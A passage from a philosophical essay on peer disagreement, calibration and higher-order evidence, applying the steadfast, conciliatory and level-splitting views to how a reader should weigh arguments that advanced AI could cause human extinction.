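Some people who worry about AI have given advice much like Kelly's early view. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies to the talk in which Cegłowski compared believers in superintelligence to visitors in funny robes. MIRI agrees that it counts against an idea if its supporters look like cranks, but adds that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Two people might both look like cranks, one predicting that UFOs will land in Greenland within a hundred years and the other predicting human-level AI in the same period. If only the second can give good arguments, MIRI thinks their looks should hardly matter once a listener has heard them both out.

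MIRI uses the Wright brothers to show what can go wrong. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason lost their money and would have done better to study the physics and engineering. MIRI makes the same point about Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat is often said to have saved a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history has done anything comparable. The same objection applies to any crank with a plan to save a billion people, so it doesn't help distinguish Borlaug from the cranks.

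MIRI defines a useful argument as one that is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, one can call him a clown or show that his claim implies 0 = 1. The insult would work just as well if he said that 2 + 2 = 4, but the proof wouldn't. This is the likelihood ratio again, and it's a good test, but the case for catastrophe has to pass it too. Detailed arguments can mislead even without an appeal to credentials, as Velikovsky's misled Alexander.

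The comparison to screening off has another problem. The insurance company can ignore a driver's age if it can see how the driver drives, but a reader can't directly see how good an argument is, only how good it seems. Evidence about the reader's own judgement therefore still matters after they have heard the argument. MIRI's principle deals with doubts about the speaker, such as those raised by the robes and the beads, but not with doubts about the listener, such as those raised by Cegłowski's memory of waiting under a Vermont streetlight for a UFO.

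The Wright brothers' success also doesn't show that studying the details is the best policy for everyone. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator would have lost to the Wrights but won nearly every other bet. Someone who knew no engineering and backed the most impressive plans might well have gone broke. MIRI answers that a policy that misses every "first" is acceptable when experiments risk little, but can be fatal when they risk a lot. That is a good reason to examine claims about extinction closely, and perhaps to take precautions against unlikely ones, but it doesn't make the claims more likely to be true.

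MIRI lists five propositions and says that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that AI could improve itself fast enough to double its abilities in something closer to weeks than years. A reader who wants to rely on their own judgement will probably do better to examine these propositions one at a time than to ask whether the whole case feels convincing.

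Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also mostly recommend that readers assess the arguments on both sides for themselves. The book's online supplement *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* discusses the disagreement among experts. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent modern AI, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. Yann LeCun, who received the Turing Award for the same line of research as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, dismisses the risk, as does Andrew Ng, another well-known AI scientist. Yudkowsky and Soares think that attempts to explain why the experts still disagree "should be treated as an afterthought".

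Yudkowsky and Soares still explain the disagreement among experts by saying that AI is an immature field, like alchemy. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, so their disagreement was a sign that people were safe. AI companies, by contrast, keep producing more capable systems without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing bombs that nobody understands, and they conclude that disagreement among experts should worry people.

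They are right that this kind of disagreement isn't reassuring. But people's judgements are less reliable in an immature field, including those of Hinton, LeCun and anyone who reads them both. If AI researchers are like alchemists, that is a reason to be less sure both that AI will be safe and that it will kill everyone. This matters because it affects how much readers can trust their own assessment of the arguments.

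### The charge of dogmatism

The steadfast view can sound like an excuse for never admitting a mistake. Aisha could reason that the gauges show she has enough fuel and she concluded that she does, so the altitude can't have affected her. She would be using her calculation to prove that her calculation is sound. Many philosophers rule this out with a principle called Independence, under which people can't dismiss doubts about a piece of reasoning by relying on that reasoning.

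Defenders of the view have several replies. Kelly has argued that dogmatism in cases like this isn't always irrational. Joshua DiPaolo distinguishes ideal thinkers, who should ignore higher-order evidence, from fallible ones, who should respect it. This distinction explains why Aisha's confidence seems both correct and reckless, but on this account, actual pilots and readers, who are fallible, should heed the warning.

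Titelbaum makes no such concession. When asked how Greg can know that he is the one who got the sum right, Titelbaum replies that his principle is a conditional. It describes what people should do if they have judged their evidence correctly, and other principles determine whether they have. He compares it with the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the steps needed to do it. Someone who is wrong about what they ought to do will take the wrong steps, but that doesn't make the rule false. Ben will also think that he should keep his answer, but he will be wrong because of his original mistake. Greg can still see how the figures lead to his answer as well as he could before he met Ben.

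This is a fair defence of the principle as an account of who is being rational, but it is little help to a reader who has finished both letters, thinks Alexander is probably right, and wonders whether to trust that impression. Advice to keep their view if they judged the evidence correctly doesn't help them find out whether they did. Greg can check his answer by doing the sum again or using a calculator. A reader can go back over the separate premises, but has no comparable way to check a credence of 20% in human extinction.

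The view is also as useful to an optimist as to a pessimist. If the evidence supports LeCun's dismissal of the danger, then on Kelly's early view he may keep his opinion despite warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and he may treat any explanation of why they are worried as an afterthought. If the evidence supports Hinton, then Hinton may treat LeCun's disagreement the same way. Each will think the evidence supports him, and a bystander who wants to know which of them may stand firm must first work out who is right about AI.

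Pinker could also use MIRI's principle that arguments screen off facts about the people who make them. Alexander faults him for guessing wrong about whether larger language models would learn to count trophies on a table. Pinker could reply that readers who have heard his arguments no longer need to know how his guesses turned out. The failed prediction would still be direct evidence about how quickly AI improves, but he could argue that they shouldn't count it as evidence about his judgement. Evidence about his judgement matters most to readers who can't assess the arguments for themselves.

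## Moving towards those who disagree (the conciliatory view)

People who can't tell whether they judged an argument correctly can still ask how often they get such questions right, and how often the people who disagree with them do. On the conciliatory view, the answers should determine how confident they are. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen gives the example of two friends who have eaten out together for years. They always tip 20% and work out each person's share in their heads. When their answers differed, they checked with a calculator, and each was right equally often. Tonight one friend gets $43 and the other $45, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Many people think the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43, even if the right answer is $43.

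Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended the best-known version of the conciliatory view, the Equal Weight View. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree about which horse won, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she could be almost certain that she had been right in most of them and was therefore the better judge, just by comparing her opinions with her friend's. Elga finds that absurd, even if she really is the better judge, and concludes that she was never entitled to be 70% confident.

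David Enoch accepts the consequence that Elga finds absurd. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025), Enoch thinks people can only start from their own beliefs, so they may treat a disagreement as the other person's mistake and trust that person less, while also becoming somewhat less sure of the disputed belief. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, because if it shows that the other person made a mistake, it no longer gives people much reason to think they made one themselves.

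Justin also gives the example of two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree and are right 80% of the time, and agree and are wrong 10% of the time. They disagree the other 10% of the time, and each is right in half of those cases. Before they compare counts, each editor should therefore be 85% confident. This should rise to about 89% if they agree and drop to 50% if they disagree. The example also shows why it matters whether anyone actually disagrees, since the 85% already allows for the possibility that someone could.

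### Independence

The friend who got $43 could easily dismiss the other answer by reasoning that the share is $43, the other friend said $45, and so the other friend must have made a mistake this time. She would be relying on her calculation to defend it, which Independence forbids. Defenders of Independence think people need the principle because anyone in a disagreement can reason this way, whether or not they have made a mistake, so the reasoning would never help anyone find one.

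Critics reply with a case in which dismissing the other person's answer seems reasonable. Both friends have now worked out the bill on paper and checked it several times with a calculator, and they still get $43 and $45. Most people who got $43 would stick with it and suspect the other friend of joking. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, thinks they can do so without breaking Independence. Two people who have really checked simple arithmetic this carefully almost never get different answers, so one of the friends is probably joking, unwell or only pretending to check. The friend who got $43 knows that none of these is true of herself. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, because she is using facts about her calculation, such as how often she checked it, without assuming that it was correct.

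A similar case involves a multiple-choice test with decoy answers. A student first picks C, then notices that she got it by counting a number twice, and switches to A. Her friend picks C. She would naturally say that the friend fell for the decoy. Christensen thinks she may dismiss the friend's answer for this reason, but only because people who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right. He then imagines a test on which half of the answers that look like decoys are correct, and the friend has been right in half of these disputes in the past. The student's mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but now it would be unreasonable for her to dismiss her friend's answer.

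Each side of the AI debate thinks the other has been taken in by a misleading argument. Some who expect catastrophe find "machines don't want anything" obviously misleading, while Pinker thinks the case for catastrophe piles one dubious assumption on another. One of them may well be right. But someone's sense that an argument is misleading is good evidence only if they have a record of judging such arguments correctly, and nobody has such a record on human extinction.

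### Calibration

Christensen applies Independence to worries that don't involve disagreement. Suppose a medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours worries that he is too tired to choose a dose. He can't dismiss that worry by pointing out that the patient's chart supports the dose he chose. Similarly, someone who rates a woman's CV slightly below a man's, knowing that people tend to undervalue women's CVs, can't dismiss the worry about bias by pointing to what the CVs say.

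Philosophers have tried to turn this idea into rules called calibration principles. The simplest is that people's confidence in a conclusion should equal the share of such conclusions they would expect to get right in the circumstances. For Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, that share is one half. If residents this tired choose correctly between two doses 60% of the time, the resident should be 60% confident in his choice.

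This simple version leaves out the chart. A resident who misreads it and is 60% confident in the wrong dose has followed the principle perfectly. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz proposed instead that the resident's reliability should determine only how confident he is, so the 60% should go to whichever dose the chart actually supports. If he has misread the chart, he can't tell that he is breaking their principle, which is the same difficulty the steadfast view faced. His error is less dangerous, though, because he is 60% confident in the wrong dose rather than 99%.

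A reader could apply the simple version to AI by looking back at startling forecasts they once gave a 40% chance. If only one in twenty came true, the reader would lower a 40% credence in catastrophe to 5%. Hardly anyone has kept such a record, so most readers have to compare their judgment with other people's instead.

### A reader at 40% and a peer at 1%

Suppose that a reader has worked through the case for catastrophe and gives it 40%, and that a friend whom the reader considers a peer has read the same things and gives it 1%. The obvious advice is to split the difference, but there is more than one way to do that. The ordinary average is 20.5%. The reader could also average the odds, which are 2 to 3 for the reader and 1 to 99 for the friend, by multiplying them and taking the square root (the geometric mean):

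√(2/3 × 1/99) ≈ 0.082

These odds are about 1 to 12, which is a credence of roughly 7.6%. Extreme opinions affect the two methods very differently. If the friend had said one in 100,000 instead of 1%, the ordinary average would only fall from 20.5% to 20%, but the geometric mean would fall from 7.6% to about 0.3%.

The result also depends on which opinions the reader and the friend average. Suppose the reader thinks it 80% likely that superhuman AI would have deadly goals and 50% likely that, if so, it could take control, which makes the chance of catastrophe 40%. The friend gives 10% to each step, which makes it 1%. Averaging these totals gives 20.5%, but averaging their figures for each step gives 45% and 30%, which multiply to 13.5%.

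Christensen points out that splitting the difference can move people in the wrong direction. A doctor is 97% confident in a dose and asks an equally good colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but she should become more confident, because the colleague has confirmed her answer.

Elga, who never recommended a formula of this kind, holds that the reader should set aside their own reasoning about AI and the friend's, and ask how likely catastrophe would have seemed if they had known only that the two of them would end up at 40% and 1%. If the reader would have expected one of the figures to be right, with no idea which, the answer is 20.5%. If the reader would have expected both people to misjudge the strength of the same evidence, about 7.6% makes more sense. If the reader would have thought them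 both hopeless at such questions, the answer is whatever the reader believed beforehand, which may not lie between the two figures.

The circumstances of the disagreement matter too. If one friend says that each person's share of a modest dinner is $28 and the other says $280, Elga thinks the first may trust her own answer, because she would have expected in advance to be right whenever the other answer looked insane to her. This reason fails if the other friend finds $28 just as insane and the two have been wrong equally often in such disputes. Many people in the AI debate find the other side's figures insane, and they have no way to check which side is usually wrong.

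The friend should also conciliate, by moving from 1% up to 7.6%, 20.5% or some other figure. The disagreement should make the friend considerably more worried, even though people often bring up disagreement to calm those who expect catastrophe.

### Who counts as a peer on AI catastrophe

Elga counts the friend as a peer if the reader, setting aside the disputed reasoning, thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Few people clearly meet that standard on AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train AI systems, but may know little about whether institutions could keep control of them. Safety researchers know the argument best, though some may have entered the field because it had already convinced them. Good forecasters have track records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Philosophers are practised at testing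 arguments, but Christensen jokes that they struggle to name any important question they have settled. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have found large differences of opinion between such groups, but haven't shown which group to trust.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's ten per cent on the grounds that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. If so, nobody is an expert on the chance of catastrophe the way meteorologists are experts on rain. But some people know far more than others about particular premises, so some opinions are still better than others.

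In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president. Green argued that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying. They have watched AI overtake much of their own work, so their testimony is strong evidence about whether superhuman AI is coming, but much weaker evidence about whether such systems would have deadly goals.

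Deferring to a field can also mean deferring to people who are themselves deferring. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012 but assuming that other researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. If many researchers made the same assumption about one another, their lack of worry reflected little independent judgement.

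Elga doubts that people on opposite sides of a large dispute can treat each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about whether humans have souls, how much rights matter and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann sets aside everything they disagree about, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Alexander and Pinker are in much the same position. They disagree about where machines' goals would come from, how far to trust trends and what intelligence is, so each could refuse to call the other a peer.

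This could make the conciliatory view too easy to escape. Brian Weatherson warns in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the Equal Weight View becomes trivial if people refuse to count as a peer anyone who rejects reasoning they find compelling. But if Ann thinks Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and thinks these qualities are mostly what lead people to the truth, she still has an independent reason to take Beth seriously. Many readers could say the same of both Alexander and Pinker.

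One rule for people who can't find neutral ground is to conciliate unless they have an independent reason to think the other person is more likely to be wrong. Christensen worries that, under this rule, someone who challenged nearly all of their beliefs at once could drive them into near-total scepticism. He suggests that they might need to conciliate only as far as they have strong independent reason to think the other person is likely to be right. Under the first rule, the reader at 40% should move a long way towards the friend at 1%. Under the second, the reader might hardly move if they have no good evidence of how reliable either person is about extinction.

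Justin offers another way to limit Independence. In the example, Rory and Max are peers on common historical knowledge, and Max announces that the Black Death never happened. Justin thinks Rory may appeal to a detailed article she has just read, because it goes beyond the knowledge on which they are peers. A reader who has followed experiments on AI systems could likewise appeal to them when disagreeing with a friend who is a peer only on general knowledge. But Justin grants that it is unclear what Rory should do if Max has read the article too. People who argue about AI have often read the same things.

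### Gowers thinks it through

The mathematician Timothy Gowers faced such a disagreement in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried to be. Until recently he had been more anxious about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI and that he had thought about it much less than about the climate.

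The second of these facts is more useful on Elga's view, because Gowers didn't have to decide who was right to know that he had given the subject little thought. He also had a motive to stay unworried. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. Someone who has avoided the arguments for fear of being convinced has a reason to distrust their own lack of concern, much as the tired resident has a reason to distrust his dose.

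Gowers responded to his disagreement with Tsimerman by studying the arguments rather than averaging their opinions. He sorts the arguments into layers. The first layer contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the second contains the standard replies, the third contains the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. In it he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he was offering Yudkowsky little more than first-layer arguments.

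That is a good reason to trust those arguments less, and it is consistent with Independence. Gowers could learn that his opponents had long had answers without himself judging whether those answers were correct. But a reader can't assume that the deepest layer of argument they have reached is the correct one. Alexander went through several layers of argument about Velikovsky and changed his mind at each.

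Gowers then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and hopes only to nudge people towards taking the problem seriously. The disagreement moved him from relative unconcern to serious uncertainty. He joined Tsimerman's panel without first resolving that uncertainty, because the stakes are so high. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

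### Ignored evidence and excessive doubt

Kelly objects that the Equal Weight View makes the distribution of opinion the only thing that matters. Two people who had carelessly guessed 40% and 1% could average their guesses and count as reasonable, whatever the evidence about AI. A conciliationist can reply that the view only tells people how to respond to a disagreement, and that responding properly doesn't make up for having guessed carelessly.

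It is harder to explain how people can be right to move away from what their evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem with a case in which Aisha's instruments logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. They still guarantee it after she notices the altitude. If people must believe what their evidence guarantees, she must believe that she has enough. If she must also heed the altitude, she can be rational only by breaking a requirement of rationality. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that higher-order evidence doesn't defeat beliefs like Aisha's. Christensen accepts that Aisha can't meet every requirement, and thinks she does better to break the requirement to believe what her evidence guarantees.

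The other common complaint is that the view would leave people with no convictions, since clever people disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga replies that peers are rarer than they seem, and that they tend to agree because people judge reliability partly by agreement on related questions. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Jonathan Matheson is willing to accept the sceptical consequences. Scepticism of this kind is not very reassuring about AI, because someone who suspends judgement about whether AI will kill everyone still thinks there is a serious chance that it will.

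### Distrusting the argument for distrust

Supporters of the conciliatory view seem obliged to doubt it, because many philosophers they respect reject it. Readers who distrust persuasive arguments have a similar problem. Alexander's case for that distrust is itself a persuasive argument, so by their own rule they should distrust it.

Suppose that the case for catastrophe would lead a reader to think catastrophe is 40% likely, and that the rule "distrust persuasive arguments" lowers this to 5%. The reader then applies the rule to itself and ends up only half sure that it is correct. If it is incorrect, the reader had no good reason to drop to 5%. Averaging 5% and 40% gives 22.5%. But the rule requires 5%, so following it seems to have led the reader to break it.

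Elga argued in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that this kind of problem refutes any conciliatory view that applies to itself. In an example of his that Littlejohn discusses, the magazine *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X. It also declares itself worthless and recommends a rival, *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all this advice. Elga's solution is to conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. He argues that the exception isn't arbitrary, because editors who recommend toasters can't consistently call a rival's conflicting recommendations better and so have to rank their own magazine first. By the same reasoning, a reader could distrust all persuasive arguments except the argument for distrusting them.

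Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, agrees that the exception isn't arbitrary but still finds it hard to believe. The reasoning behind Elga's position is as difficult as other philosophy, and excellent philosophers reject it. To stay certain of it, a person would have to think they are unusually reliable on this one topic or happened to be lucky.

Christensen also thinks something must be wrong with the objection, because it proves too much. Suppose someone thinks about a complex issue for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them smarter, thought about it for a long time and independently reached the opposite conclusion. Surely this should make the person less confident. But the principle behind that judgment could face the same kind of opposition, so if the objection works against the conciliatory view, it also works against this minimal humility.

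Christensen argues that the objection relies on an extra assumption. A reader who came to doubt the rule of distrust could leave their credence in catastrophe at 5%, and would then be obeying the rule perfectly. Moving back up makes sense only if people's beliefs should fit their opinions about what is rational to believe. Conciliationists can't easily give up that assumption, since it is why they think disagreement should change anyone's mind. Christensen concludes that respecting signs of one's own error and keeping one's beliefs in line with one's opinion of the evidence are both genuine ideals. They usually agree, but in a case like this the reader will fall short of one of them whatever they believe. He admits that this probably means giving up hope of a simple theory of rational belief.

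One could instead look for a stable compromise. A reader who follows the rule will be only half sure that it is correct, but without it they would be fully sure. If they average these two levels of confidence, weighted by their confidence in the rule, that confidence settles at two-thirds, as the philosopher Matt Weiner worked out for a similar case. Their credence in catastrophe would then be about 17%. Christensen finds this reasoning odd, because the possibility that the rule is correct makes the reader less confident in it, while the possibility that it is wrong makes them more confident.

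Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that new defences of the view won't help, because other philosophers will almost certainly dispute those too. Justin replies that Dixon treats conciliation as giving up a belief, whereas people who adjust their credences can keep some confidence in the view. For example, a philosopher who has a credence of 0.9 in a conciliatory principle and averages with a peer at 0.5 ends up at 0.7. Justin grants that cases like this, where the peer suspends judgement, are quite special, but he argues that the view can also survive some outright opposition. He thinks it is still an open question whether evidence of one's own unreliability should change one's beliefs, and that if it should, the conciliatory view is probably right.

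The rule of distrust is easier to defend if it is as narrow as Alexander's, which didn't affect most of his everyday reasoning. The claim that persuasive arguments often mislead isn't startling, and people can accept it without a clever argument. A few cranks who contradicted one another were enough to convince Alexander. A reader with a rule this narrow has much less reason to apply it to itself, and can doubt the case for catastrophe without doubting the rule as much.

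## Believing the argument while doubting your judgement (level-splitting)

Most defenders of the steadfast and conciliatory views agree that people's confidence in a claim should fit their opinion of how well the evidence supports it. Level-splitters deny this. They think evidence should affect only beliefs about its own subject. Facts about how developers train AI systems should therefore determine how likely a reader thinks catastrophe is, while the reader's history of falling for persuasive books should affect only their confidence that they weighed those facts properly. If the facts about AI support a 40% credence in catastrophe, the reader should have that credence, even while thinking that the facts probably support a much lower one.

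Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, reject this view but explain its appeal with the case of an anaesthetist called Anton. He correctly works out from a patient's records that dose B is right. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's food, and adds that doctors in this state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary, but neither man knows that. Since the confession is about Anton rather than the patient, it isn't obvious why it should change his mind about the dose. Similarly, in ethics, a woman can be obliged to keep a promise even if misleading evidence makes it reasonable for her to think she should break it.

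The drawback is epistemic akrasia, because Anton would have to think "B is the right dose, but my evidence may well not support B". Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson directly defend beliefs roughly like this, while Timothy Williamson, Ralph Wedgwood and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio mostly accept them as a consequence of their other views. In *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, Leon describes Williamson's example of a woman who competently draws a conclusion from a very long chain of reasoning. Williamson thinks she knows the conclusion, even though people often make mistakes in deductions that long and her evidence makes it likely that she doesn't know it.

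### Rules for heeding a warning

Lasonen-Aarnio came to her view by asking what rules a person would have to follow if signs of error could always defeat a belief. In Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, a woman named Suzy forms a belief by following a correct rule of reasoning, then gets misleading evidence that she reasoned badly. Like Aisha, she seems required both to keep her belief and to give it up.

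One solution is to add an exception to the rule Suzy followed, so that she should trust her reasoning unless she has evidence that it went wrong. But she could then get evidence that she had misapplied the new rule, or that the exception was a mistake, and she would need another exception for that. Similarly, a reader might decide to believe any argument they can't fault except on subjects where they are gullible, and then learn that they are bad at recognising those subjects.

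A single rule could instead list the right response to every possible situation, including every possible warning. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone reading this "Über-rule" off a chart when a trustworthy oracle says that the chart is wrong about their situation. If warnings can defeat a rule's recommendation, this one defeats whatever the chart recommends. A defender of the rule could leave that entry blank, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state such a rule in a finite set of useful generalisations, or be guided by it. The Über-rule would also mean that the ordinary rules of logic were never correct, since people should sometimes stop following them.

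Another option is to rank the rules, putting "heed signs of error" above the rules of inference. That takes a further rule, and people could get evidence that its ranking is wrong. Either nothing can defeat the ranking rule, which makes it another Über-rule, or the ranking rules need ranking too, and so on endlessly. Lasonen-Aarnio also considers saying that Suzy faces a dilemma and will be irrational whatever she believes. But most people who take warnings seriously want to say that Suzy would do better to heed hers, and Lasonen-Aarnio thinks they can't say so without ranking the rules again.

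She concludes that it can be rational to keep a belief despite strong evidence that the belief is irrational. Suzy may have good reason to think a rule is flawed, but that doesn't mean she should stop following it.

Lasonen-Aarnio grants that she has no conclusive argument against either the Über-rule or an endless ranking, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darren Bradley has defended the Über-rule. Her own solution also requires some rules that no warning can defeat. Conciliationists could accept that and choose a different rule to protect, as Elga did when he exempted his view of disagreement from itself. Her argument is strongest against the claim that evidence of error always defeats a belief, but a reader who only wants to be careful with alarming arguments doesn't need a rule that would hold even if an oracle warned against it.

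### The sleepy detective

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, argues that epistemic akrasia licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. Her best-known example is Sam, a police detective who spends a night studying codes, photographs and letters and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels, which the evidence does support. But his partner, Alex, reminds him that nine of his last ten late-night investigations were sloppy, and that he is always very confident but almost always wrong about what the evidence supports. Sam believes her. A level-splitter would say Sam should stay confident that Lucy is the thief while also thinking that his evidence probably doesn't point to her.

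Sam would then have to think he had reached the truth by luck, since he would believe that Lucy did it but that his evidence doesn't support that. He might even decide that the letters and photographs point to an innocent person, when all he has learned tonight is that he is tired. Anton's position is more alarming, because he could tell the chef that his confidence in dose B is probably irrational, but that B is the right dose and should be given.

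Leon replies that a level-splitter needn't draw any conclusion about where the evidence points. Sam could have no opinion on that, or wait until morning to form one. This spares him the strange belief that the letters are misleading, but he still has to decide whether to arrest Lucy tonight, and he is sure she is guilty. Leon also suggests that Sam could become less confident of Lucy's guilt, which would be sensible but is what the conciliatory view recommends.

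The problem gets worse when the situation repeats. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton working out doses for one patient after another, always correctly. He is confident of each dose, so he can look back and conclude that he got them all right. A doctor who is right only 60% of the time would hardly ever manage that, so he decides that the mushrooms can't have affected him. Epistemologists call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source's own results to prove that the source is reliable.

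A reader of alarming arguments could do the same. Suppose they have good evidence that they judge such arguments correctly only half the time. They read ten, on subjects such as AI, engineered viruses and collapsing birth rates, and judge them all sound. Suppose all ten really are sound. According to the level-splitter, the reader should be nearly certain of each verdict, so they give themselves ten out of ten. Someone who is right half the time would get that score about once in a thousand attempts, while someone who is right 95% of the time would get it about 60% of the time. The score is therefore about 600 times as probable if the reader is right 95% of the time. Even if they had put the odds at 100 to 1 against being that good a judge, they would now put them at about 6 to 1 in favour.

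The reader has marked their ten verdicts against those same ten verdicts, without checking whether any were correct. A gullible person who believed every alarming argument would also have got full marks, as would a sceptic who rejected all ten. The score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of how good a judge the reader is.

Level-splitters could forbid people to use their verdicts as evidence about their own judgement, but the ban would be hard to explain. Someone who is nearly certain that an argument is sound, and remembers calling it sound, can hardly avoid noticing that they seem to have got it right. A better explanation of the problem is that the reader was never entitled to be so sure of each verdict. If they had matched their confidence to their reliability, as calibration principles require, they would have been 50% confident in each. They would then have expected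 to get about five right, just as they did before they started, and would have had no surprising record to explain.

### The unmarked clock

Several critics of level-splitting, including Horowitz, still think akrasia is occasionally rational, largely because of Williamson's case of a clock with no markings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Chloe looks at the clock's minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next and points somewhere near where the 4 would be. She can't tell exactly which minute it shows, but she should give the most credence to the true position and less to positions further away.

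Suppose that eyesight like hers justifies a credence of 40% in the true minute and 30% in each of the minutes beside it. The hand is at 20, so Chloe rightly gives 40% to 20 and 30% each to 19 and 21, which makes her 60% confident that the hand is at either 19 or 21. That confidence is rational if the hand is at 20. But if the hand is at 19, she should have given 40% to 19, 30% each to 18 and 20, and nothing to 21, so she should have been only 40% confident that it was at 19 or 21. The same is true if the hand is at 21. Since she is 60% confident that it is at one of those two minutes, she is also 60% confident that her confidence is too high.

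Yet Chloe has no reason to lower her confidence. It is too high only if the hand is at 19 or 21, which is what she suspects. If someone reliable told her that her confidence was irrationally high, she should become certain that the hand was at 19 or 21.

Horowitz allows akrasia in cases like this because the evidence is what she calls falsity-guiding, meaning that it tends to support a claim when the claim is false. Detectives, by contrast, normally expect letters and photographs to point to the guilty person. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and Smithies, don't accept the clock case because they deny that a rational person can be unsure what her evidence is or what it supports.

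In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen distinguishes good akrasia from bad more generally, by asking whether the belief's being irrational would be a sign that it is inaccurate. He imagines a student, Chitra, whose philosophy professors have convinced her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational, but who admit that beliefs based on past experience tend to be true. Every sandwich Chitra has eaten has nourished her, so she is confident that the one she has just bought will nourish rather than poison her, though she thinks her confidence is irrational. Christensen sees nothing wrong with this, because her professors have given her no reason to worry about the sandwich. An exhausted doctor who knows that she miscalculates doses when she is tired is in a different position, because if her confidence in a dose is irrational, the dose may well be wrong.

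By this test, a reader who finds the case for AI catastrophe convincing is in the detective's position. The claim that persuasive arguments often mislead is a warning about accuracy, because an argument misleads by making people confident of something false. To be in Chloe's position, the reader would have to think that catastrophe was more likely if they had been too easily convinced of it, and they have no obvious reason to think so.

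Some doubts about estimates of catastrophe look more like Chitra's. A reader might come to believe that a probability is rational only if it comes from a record of similar cases. They could then admit that their 20% isn't rational by that standard and still expect catastrophe with that much confidence. Gold's objection to Hubinger's ten per cent, that no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI, can sound like this. But a reader who takes the objection seriously has a reason to doubt the figure's accuracy as well as its rationality, because predictions from a field with no record may be badly wrong.

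### One standard for evidence and another for caution

If Sam defers to Alex, he also loses something, because the letters and photographs really do point to Lucy. Two-norm views are meant to account for this by applying two standards to him, one requiring him to believe what the evidence supports and the other requiring him to be cautious.

Philosophers disagree about what the two standards are. Alex Worsnip distinguishes responding to evidence from being coherent. On his view, Sam responds to his evidence by staying confident, and keeps his beliefs in line with his opinion of that evidence by giving way. Paul Silva thinks evidence can justify a claim for someone who still can't believe it in a justified way, which would explain why acting on it seems wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio separates a rational belief from a reasonable believer. She thinks people who ignore signs of their own mistakes deserve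 criticism even if they happen to be right, because the same habit will usually lead them to false conclusions.

A reader who applies both standards may get two figures for AI catastrophe, say 40% and 5%, but must choose one when deciding whether to change career or support a law. Lasonen-Aarnio's distinction suggests using the more cautious 5%, at least for readers who expect to meet many more convincing arguments, because a bad habit of trusting such arguments would mislead them more often. In practice, that is close to the conciliatory view. The other standard still gives readers a reason to recheck the premises, because if the evidence does support 40%, they are seriously underestimating the danger.

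### Independent impressions

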